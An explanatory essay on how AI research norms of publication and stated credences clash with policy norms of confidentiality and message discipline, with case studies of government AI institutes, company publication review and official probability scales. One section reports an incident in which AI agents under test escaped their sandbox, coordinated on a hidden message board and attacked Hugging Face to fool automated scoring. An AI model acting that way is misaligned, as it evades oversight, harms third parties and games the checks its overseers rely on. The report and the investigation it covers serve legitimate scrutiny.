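# Conflicting professional norms in AI research and AI policy work

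## What research and policy work each expect of their members

Professional norms are the rules of conduct, written or unwritten, that people in an occupation expect one another to follow. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect their colleagues to publish what they find, state how sure they are and criticise weak work openly. People who do policy work for legislators, ministries and campaigns expect their colleagues to keep confidences, stick to an agreed position and stay on good terms with people they disagree with. This difference matters more as the two groups mix. Governments now hire AI researchers and call them to testify, and some researchers, particularly in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), have taken policy jobs.

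Some of the resulting friction is a clash of interests, but Amy Zegart, in *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, attributed much of the trouble between Washington and Silicon Valley to culture. She argued that officials and engineers have different views of what government is for, how change comes about and what makes a career meaningful. She was writing about company engineers in general, and she conceded that culture is hard to measure and can vary widely within a single agency. The same caution applies to any list of norms, because people profess norms more consistently than they follow them.

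### The norms of research

The standard account of scientific norms is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He wrote it when totalitarian governments were attacking the independence of science. He inferred the norms from what scientists did, what they wrote about their calling and what made them indignant. He identified four, all of which serve to extend reliable knowledge.

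- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or class of the person who makes it.
- "Communism", which later writers often call communalism: findings belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm.
- Disinterestedness: scientists do not bend results to their own advantage. Merton did not think them unusually virtuous. Colleagues check their results, so cheating rarely pays.
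- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and they examine beliefs that churches, states and businesses would prefer to leave alone.

Merton's example of someone who broke the second norm was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Other scientists admired his talent, but by science's institutional standards his modesty was a fault. Merton also saw that scientists will race to publish if recognition is all they own of a discovery and they must publish to get it.

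Machine learning researchers compete to publish first by posting preprints, papers put on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, from a master's student to a full professor, and nine described preprinting as a norm of their community. One had picked it up from her adviser without ever discussing it. The interviewees wanted to be visible among a flood of papers, feared that rivals would publish the same idea first, and had little faith in peer review. One recalled that the main conference in his field had dropped a rule against posting or tweeting about a paper in the two months before submission. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common preprinting is, but the reasons are the ones Merton's account would predict. The norm also varies by field, and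 another interviewee's former adviser, in biotechnology, had refused to let her post her master's thesis.

In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. This limit on preprinting matters for policy because position papers argue for a view, which makes them well suited to what computer scientists want to tell governments.

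People in AI safety also follow a custom that goes beyond what most scientists ask of one another, which Luke Muehlhauser called "reasoning transparency" in a 2017 guide for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He argued that readers of any analysis want to know how far to change their minds, and that many scientific papers give them little help because they omit the level of confidence behind each claim. He advised writers to state their confidence in every major claim and the kind of support they have for it, including admissions such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". A word like "likely" is enough for minor points, but for claims central to the argument he sometimes preferred a probability, partly because readers understand words such as "plausible" differently. (Some official bodies address this problem with scales that tie each phrase to a range of probability.)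 One of his examples is Open Philanthropy's own estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". He admitted that some of his own numbers were unstable and hard to justify, but he stated them to show readers what he believed.

Such a belief is called a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 30% in rain tomorrow should be willing to take a bet that wins more than seven pounds for every three at risk. The best-known credence in the field is p(doom), the probability someone gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers publish, and it spread widely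 in 2023. Speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when, so more than one of a person's estimates could be called their p(doom). In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

### The norms of policy work

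Much of policy work consists of speaking for a principal, the elected member, minister or agency head for whom a staff member works. In a US congressional office, the principal is the senator or representative. A chief of staff typically runs the office, and a legislative director supervises the policy staff. Below the director, legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects, and legislative correspondents draft replies to voters. A legislative assistant who thinks a bill on AI testing is a mistake can say so in a memo and argue the point to her supervisors, perhaps even to the member. If the member backs the bill anyway, the assistant helps to pass it and tells visitors that the office supports it.

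Congressional staff have considerable power because members spend only about a quarter of their time on policy and delegate heavily. One House staffer may cover technology along with finance, energy and foreign affairs. Committee staff, who answer to the committee's chair or to its senior member from the minority party, usually take the lead on the details of legislation. But staff don't have their names on public documents, and people outside Washington may find it hard to tell what they did. This looks unattractive to a researcher, whose career depends on authorship. The democratic argument for it is that voters chose the member and can remove the member, so the member should take public responsibility for the position.

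In Britain, the equivalent duties are written down in the UK government's *The Civil Service code*, which forms part of each civil servant's contract and rests on an Act of 2010. Its four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must set out the facts truthfully, correct errors as soon as possible, present the options accurately and not ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice. Most researchers would agree to all of that, but the limits on who hears the advice would surprise them. An official gives it to ministers, needs a minister's authorisation for any contact with the media, and must not disclose official information without authority, even after leaving the job. Once ministers have decided, the official must not frustrate the policy by declining to act on it. An official who believes an instruction breaches the Code can complain to a manager, then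 to the independent Civil Service Commission, and if that fails must carry out the instruction or resign.

The Code also requires political impartiality. Civil servants must serve the government of the day, whatever its party, and behave so that a future government of another party could trust them too. An official who publishes a fierce attack on the opposition's AI policy therefore creates a problem, even if the attack is entirely correct, because the opposition may win the next election and have to rely on that official.

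The Code does not explain why deliberation should be confidential. The usual defence is that people who deliberate in private can change their minds. An official can propose a licensing scheme and drop it after a colleague criticises it, without newspapers reporting a retreat. For the same reason, the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold many internal memos that precede a decision. A research group's weekly meeting works in much the same way, but researchers expect their reasoning to appear eventually in the paper. Officials may never publish theirs, and some must submit even private writing for clearance before publication, a requirement known as prepublication review.

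People who work on legislation face further expectations, because bills pass with the support of coalitions, groups that back the same measure for different reasons. A bill in Congress normally has to get through committee, both chambers and the president, and a minority in the Senate can often block it. At most about a tenth of introduced bills become law. A children's charity, a trade union and a group worried about human extinction might all want the same reporting duty for AI companies. They are more likely to stay allied if none of them publicly criticizes the others' reasons. Campaigns therefore expect their members to practice message discipline, which means keeping their public statements to an agreed line.

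The agreed line usually falls inside the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without losing standing. It is named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, who held that an idea's political prospects depend mainly on whether it falls within this range, and much less on what individual politicians prefer. Because the range moves over time, people with unusual views can choose between two methods. They can play the inside game, seeking influence through private access to decision-makers, which rewards those who stay within the window. Or they can play the outside game, seeking influence through public pressure, which may widen the window, though they may lose their access as a result.

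### The two sets side by side

| Research norm | Policy norm | Purpose of each | Cost of breaking each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings promptly and in full | Keep deliberations and official information confidential | Research: others can check the work and build on it. Policy: officials can try out options and drop them | Research: the author loses credit and invites suspicion. Policy: the official loses access, and possibly the job |
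| State your confidence and your grounds | Keep to the wording that the principal or campaign has agreed | Research: readers can tell how far to change their minds. Policy: the principal decides what to commit to | Research: readers cannot weigh the claim. Policy: the principal has to answer for a number someone else chose |
| Criticise weak work in public, whoever wrote it | Settle disputes with allies in private | Research: errors come to light. Policy: groups with different reasons keep backing the same bill | Research: errors survive. Policy: allies leave, and opponents quote the critic |
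| Follow the evidence in your own name | Speak for the principal; as a civil servant, be able to serve any government | Research: no sponsor dictates the result. Policy: voters know whom to hold responsible, and new ministers can keep their officials | Research: colleagues suspect bias. Policy: the present or the next principal stops listening |

### The roles in which people cross

How much these norms conflict depends on the job. A legislative fellow is often a researcher who works in a congressional office for about a year, funded by an outside programme. During that time the fellow follows the office's rules, much as a permanent staffer does, and speaks for the member of Congress.

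Officials in government AI institutes face a more awkward mixture of expectations. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ researchers to test AI models and publish some of their work, but these researchers are government staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces Christiano's path from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and then to head of safety at the US centre. A researcher who makes this kind of move brings everything they have published, including any p(doom), into an office where a stray remark can be taken for government policy.

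An expert witness before a legislative committee stays closer to research, at least in form, because the testimony is public and the witness can give a personal view. But the witness is speaking to politicians, a lay audience. Merton thought that disinterestedness depended on fellow experts who could check a claim, and he expected more abuse of expert authority wherever scientists dealt mainly with lay people. An official before the same committee is in a different position, since civil servants answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

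Think-tank analysts publish under their own names, as researchers do, but choose subjects and timing to suit the people they hope will read them. Some try to be what Roger Pielke Jr. calls an honest broker, an adviser who sets out the range of options without arguing for one, while others recommend a particular bill. Advocates have already chosen a position and usually work in coalitions, so message discipline matters most for them. Company policy staff also have a principal, their employer, which has products to sell, and their listeners generally know this and discount what they hear.

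### How far each side keeps its own norms

Neither side fully follows its own norms. In research, the clearest departure is commercial. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and mostly raised concerns about how they would look. He said people stopped proposing projects they did not expect to be approved. A former OpenAI researcher also described a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but they describe message discipline inside a research organisation.

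Safety researchers outside the companies have a different weakness. Many skip conferences and journals because peer review is slow and often poor, and publish instead on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where membership depends on winning the trust of existing members. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons such researchers gave him for avoiding mainstream venues, and one was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Candour within such a small circle falls well short of the scrutiny by strangers that universalism and organized skepticism call for.

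Surveys of scientists in general show a similar but milder pattern. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a large study by Anderson, Martinson and De Vries in which scientists with funding from the US National Institutes of Health thought their typical colleague was closer to secrecy, self-interest and dogmatism than to Merton's norms. The results are more favourable when researchers are asked about the ideals themselves. In the 2024 survey *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, small majorities backed communalism, universalism and organised scepticism. Disinterestedness had less support, as a small majority thought that researchers should change their interests to get funding. These results may not hold for AI researchers in particular.

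Policy people also break their own rules, and more publicly. Members of Congress denounce one another daily and introduce many bills only to send a message, with no hope of passing them. In Britain, special advisers, the political appointees who work alongside civil servants, are exempt from the Civil Service Code's requirements of objectivity and impartiality. Enforcement against civil servants themselves is weak. *Civil Service Code*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that the Civil Service Commission can investigate a breach and publish its findings but cannot punish anyone. In September 2020 the head of the civil service, Mark Sedwill, had to tell officials that they could work on the UK Internal Market Bill without breaching the Code, even though the bill might break international law, because ministers had deemed it legal.

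Much of this freedom, however, belongs to principals. A senator can go on television and call a rival's bill a disgrace, but the legislative assistant who drafted that line would be unwise to post it under her own name. The same applies to a researcher who joins the office on a fellowship.

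## Publishing findings and keeping confidences

A university researcher who discovers that a new AI model can break into a common type of server without human help would expect to publish within weeks. At a government institute, an AI company or an organisation that tests models under a confidentiality agreement, other people can delay, change or block the paper, and their reasons differ.

At the university, most of the people who can delay the paper are close to it. Her co-authors have to agree to submit, and a supervisor can tell a student to wait. An ethics board can block a study that might harm its human subjects, but it rarely considers results. Companies that fund university research usually get a month or two to read the draft, so that they can remove their confidential information and file patents, since publishing first can forfeit patent rights. She would probably also choose to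 follow a custom of computer security and tell the maker of the server software before anyone else, giving it perhaps 90 days to fix the flaw before she publishes.

American universities have a legal reason to refuse sponsors a veto over publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government is supposed to leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted and classify whatever it wants to keep secret. Export-control rules also exempt fundamental research, but a university that grants such a veto can lose the exemption and may then need a licence before some foreign students can join the project.

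### Government AI institutes

A researcher at a government AI institute answers to a department and often has to deal with an AI company as well, because institutes test models that companies have not yet released. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, spent most of 2024 on loan to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described detailed agreements with the companies on how the institute got access to their models and when it could share information about its tests. The companies took part voluntarily. Reich thought this suited them because they could say that they were not the ones evaluating their own models, and he knew of none that had pulled out. Still, an institute that can only ask for access has a strong reason not to publish over a company's objection if it hopes to test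 the next model.

Staff at the US institute also worried about how people would interpret what they published. They ran a narrow range of tests, mainly on national security risks, and Reich said they were careful to explain that they were not certifying models as safe.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, sets out what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. It recommends as much openness as possible by default, with evaluators publishing the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. It advises withholding three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons; methods for getting round a model's safeguards; and test questions that could end up in the training data of later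 models before those models are tested on them.

How much an evaluator releases also depends on who will receive it. The researcher with the server finding might tell the public how often the model succeeded, with a margin of error and a general description of the tasks. The researcher could share the tasks themselves with other governments' institutes, and the full details of the weakness with the developer, which has to fix it. Where a dataset must stay secret, the Canadian institute suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. Its reasons for withholding information do not include saving a minister or a company from embarrassment. The institutes have not settled how much to share, however. In notes on a discussion between evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) called this an open question, because a full account of a method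 can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

In return for these limits, a researcher gets influence. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the British institute, and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) called it his favourite job to date. Within days of arriving, he was advising on the wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He found that research at the institute turned into policy unusually directly, and that very senior officials wanted to understand AI. He also wrote that friction with government procedures had eased in many ways, because results tend to earn a team more freedom. He was leaving for family reasons, to start a non-profit in California, and he does not mention any dispute over publication or describe the institute's rules on it.

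Some of the institute's work is public, and Irving mentioned that its results on Anthropic's Mythos model had spread widely among governments. But much of the activity was behind the scenes, and he could only write "I assure you it is happening" about that work. Outsiders cannot check this, and the people who did the work may struggle to get credit for it. That is a sacrifice for a scientist if, as Merton thought, recognition is all a discoverer gets to keep.

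### Clearances, official secrets and drafts

Some government researchers agree to submit their writing for review even after they leave the job. An official may need to read intelligence reports to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. US officials who gain access to the most tightly held kind, called sensitive compartmented information, sign an agreement to submit any later writing that draws on it or describes it for prepublication review. The duty lasts for life and covers fiction. The standard form of this agreement gives the agency 30 working days to respond. That is about six weeks, a long time in a field where people post preprints to avoid being beaten to a result. People with an ordinary security clearance must never disclose classified information, but their standard agreement does not require them to submit every manuscript for review. Some agencies, including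 the CIA, have stricter rules.

American courts strictly enforce agreements to submit writing for government review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his profits because he had broken his promise to let the agency review it first. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former officials who argued that the rules were vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. Reviewers may remove only classified material from a former official's work. An author who thinks they have removed too much can appeal or sue, but cannot publish the disputed passage in the meantime.

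Under the Civil Service Management Code, British officials must get clearance before they publish anything that draws on official information or experience, and they need permission to publish memoirs even after they leave. A paper by an AI Security Institute researcher about her own tests draws on official experience, so it needs clearance. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, serving and former officials commit a criminal offence if they make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and international relations. For members of the intelligence services, any unauthorised disclosure about intelligence is an offence, and prosecutors do not have to prove damage.

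The law on deliberative documents, by contrast, concerns what the public can demand. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold internal memos only if it reasonably foresees that release would do harm. It generally has to hand over factual passages that it can separate from the advice, and the protection lapses after 25 years. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 similarly protects the formulation of government policy, but officials have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Once ministers have decided, statistics that informed the decision lose this protection.

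Separating facts from advice is harder in a draft report than in a statute. In 2013, US government biologists concluded in draft opinions that a proposed rule on cooling water at power plants and factories would jeopardize protected species. Their agencies did not adopt the drafts. The Environmental Protection Agency revised the rule, and the final opinion in 2014 found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked to see the drafts, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agencies could withhold them because the agencies had not treated them as final.

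This case fairly tests the argument that officials need privacy to think. The biologists raised a problem, the rule changed, and nobody had to defend a first version in the newspapers. But a scientist outside government could not compare the draft with the final opinion and judge whether the change in the rule justified the change in the conclusion. A draft evaluation of an AI model could raise the same difficulty, and the company that built the model may also be commenting on the draft.

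### Company researchers

A researcher at an AI company has signed a contract that forbids her to disclose confidential information, usually both during the job and after it. The company's reviewers can object that her paper reveals a trade secret, creates a legal risk or would look bad. The last objection gives them wider grounds for refusal than US government reviewers have when they review a former intelligence officer's book. But once she has left the company, she can study the same question with public data and publish what she likes, as long as she does not use the company's secrets.

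Some companies have also tried to restrict that freedom. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise. Pressure can also be informal. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to an academic paper that Helen Toner had co-written while she sat on OpenAI's board.

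The law overrides company secrecy only in limited cases. A 2016 US statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but neither law gives researchers the right to publish their papers.

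Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's limits on publishing but came to find them too tight. He had led the company's policy research and then advised its executives on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not easily publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable for companies to impose but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much."

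This was one of three reasons, and Brundage found it hard to say which mattered most. He also wanted to be less biased, and he felt he had done much of what he had set out to do at the company. Concerns about bias affect how readers treat even the papers that pass review. People often dismissed claims of rapid AI progress from people in the industry as hype, so he expected to be more persuasive outside it, although he would lose access to some information about the newest systems.

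OpenAI's economists had belonged to Brundage's team until shortly before he left, when they moved under the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing the economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. The dispute reportedly led at least two staff members to resign, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Wired's headline, which CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reproduced, the departing researcher alleged a drift into advocacy. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

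Four people close to the situation, not all of whom Wired named, supported the allegation. Some insiders thought the company preferred to promote positive results, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI has since published work on job losses. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* describes a study by the company's economists that put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, but found that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear. OpenAI is therefore willing to publish on the subject, but a company that favoured reassuring results would also have been willing to publish this study, so it does little to settle the dispute.

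Selective release is hard to detect because every published paper can be sound. A team might complete ten good studies, six showing benefits and four showing harms. If the company releases all six favourable studies and only one of the others, readers see six favourable results out of seven, and peer reviewers would find nothing wrong with the seven papers. Medicine faced a similar problem with drug trials, and its leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, so that anyone could count the unpublished trials. No comparable register exists for research inside AI companies.

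### An outside evaluator at OpenAI

An outside evaluator doesn't have to please a boss at the company, but she needs the company's permission to see anything. METR accepted this arrangement in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day in August as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

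The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. They ruled out others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. The investigators talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated.

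Under the agreement, METR and Redwood were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. METR also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important that the text did not acknowledge. The acknowledged redactions protect intellectual property. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the authors paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

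Readers can see those gaps but not what the investigators themselves chose to soften or leave out. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate. These concerns affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their substantive claims and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences it changed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her own opinions separately on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot and made clear that she was not speaking for her employer.

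In exchange for these terms, the public learned things it probably could not have learned otherwise. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the test answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. According to Forlini, OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents and contained no code.

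The private exchange of drafts also improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen more broadly. A report published after the first visit would have been much weaker.

Without the transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the analysis to check for errors. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short chunks of text a model processes), so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They expected that other errors remained. With an ordinary scientific paper, a rival group could ask for the data and look for errors itself.

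The dispute after publication was mostly about scope. In comments on the report at LessWrong, one reader argued that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period under review. He thought METR should have asked for the earlier records and, if OpenAI refused, either withdrawn publicly or prominently disclosed the gap. METR had stated in the report that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and that this was out of scope, so readers were at least told about the limit. Withdrawing would have sent a stronger signal about OpenAI, but most of the findings would have been lost. METR's scope was also limited in an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests for an openly available model, where a recommendation counted only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR made 17 such recommendations, but flaws that would take longer to fix were outside its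 remit.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI could not do either.

The limits soon became a political issue. On 9 September the US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information. Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had given them data from only one week. The agreed period was in fact 18 days, though nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. He also pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The posts were public, so those researchers did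 not need OpenAI's permission to read them. But the posts could not give them the agents' private reasoning or interviews with the staff who were investigating, both of which METR had.

Evaluators can strengthen their position a little by publishing their terms in advance. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, applies written principles, based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to every assessment. Blumenthal wants to go further and make independent audits compulsory through his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less need to worry about losing future work with a developer. Congress would still have to decide who could redact their reports and on what grounds.

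## Stating probabilities in numbers or in words

Advisers have to tell officials how sure they are of their findings, but the usual words for this mean different things to different people. In March 1951, American intelligence officers warned the government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that drew up such estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

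The board's confusion troubled Kent more than the State Department's. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what was likely to happen.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable. He authorised the invasion, and it failed.

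Researchers prefer numbers partly because numbers prevent this kind of mistake and partly because they have more uses. If one adviser says 5% and another says 30%, they can see how far apart they are and look for the assumption behind the difference. Advisers can also weigh a numerical probability against the cost of a precaution. Once the outcomes of enough predictions are known, anyone can check whether the events an adviser called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

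Some of officials' reasons for preferring words are good. A number can make a guess look like a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal phrases in 2007 by arguing that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Numbers also get separated from their caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how a foreign country might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not yet exist, and it printed a warning across them in red in case someone detached them from the text.

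Vague words also help people to agree. Kent's board could approve "serious possibility" because each member could interpret it to match his own odds. Members of a committee or coalition could likewise sign a statement that AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, even if one puts the chance at 2% and another at 40%. Their agreement is useful for passing a bill, but the minister who receives the statement learns very little about the risk.

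A less admirable reason for using words is that a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on the accuracy of their judgements because the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Most researchers would see the possibility of criticism as a reason to collect the data.

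### Official scales

Kent proposed a table tying five phrases to odds, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). He wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Some colleagues liked the idea, but others laughed at it, and those he called "poets" argued that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent sided with the "mathematicians", but he conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. He gave up on printing the table at the back of every estimate. Wark's survey, published in a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other phrases.

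US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Later amendments dealt with matters such as training and left the directive in force, and the Federation of American Scientists still listed it among the current directives in July 2026. Analysts must choose their terms from one of two sets:

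| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by a given date. On this scale, she has to write "very unlikely". A minister who reads those words may well move on to the next item, but would probably call an urgent meeting if told that a dam above a city had a 10% chance of failing.

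Two advisers who put the probability of a catastrophe at 6% and 19% would both write "very unlikely", even though the second thinks it more than three times as likely as the first does. That difference could matter a great deal to a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention. An adviser would have to switch to "unlikely" if her estimate rose from 19% to 21%, but not if it rose from 6% to 19%.

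Kent had noticed a version of this problem. He observed in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who called it "improbable" would probably sound more dismissive than he intended. He thought a few more words would solve this. The text of ICD 203 does not forbid an analyst to add "about one in ten" after "very unlikely", though individual agencies can be stricter. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but in its 2015 guidance the agency said it did not condone them.

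Analysts may not use the official scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage had applied the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote plain "likely" or "unlikely", and much of their best work went out in quick emails and phone calls. He proposed cutting the scale's seven bands to four because he doubted that anyone could forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a minister should not assume an official's "unlikely" follows the official scale.

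ICD 203 also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, explain why the two differ and note that analysts often struggle to define confidence. Someone can be completely confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% while admitting that a week's reading could move the figure to 3% or 30%. The directive does not let analysts combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, so she would need one sentence calling the catastrophe very unlikely and another saying that her confidence is low and why. She can use the second sentence to address the objection that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis.

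### How readers understand the phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses its own scale, in which "very unlikely" means 0–10%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "likely" at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. A legislator who hears from both has to know which scale each is using.

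Readers do not necessarily follow a published scale. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. These readers took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. One test sentence said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of over 90%, but according to Fordham University, where David Budescu works, only a small minority of readers interpreted it that way, and the vast majority put it at around 70%.

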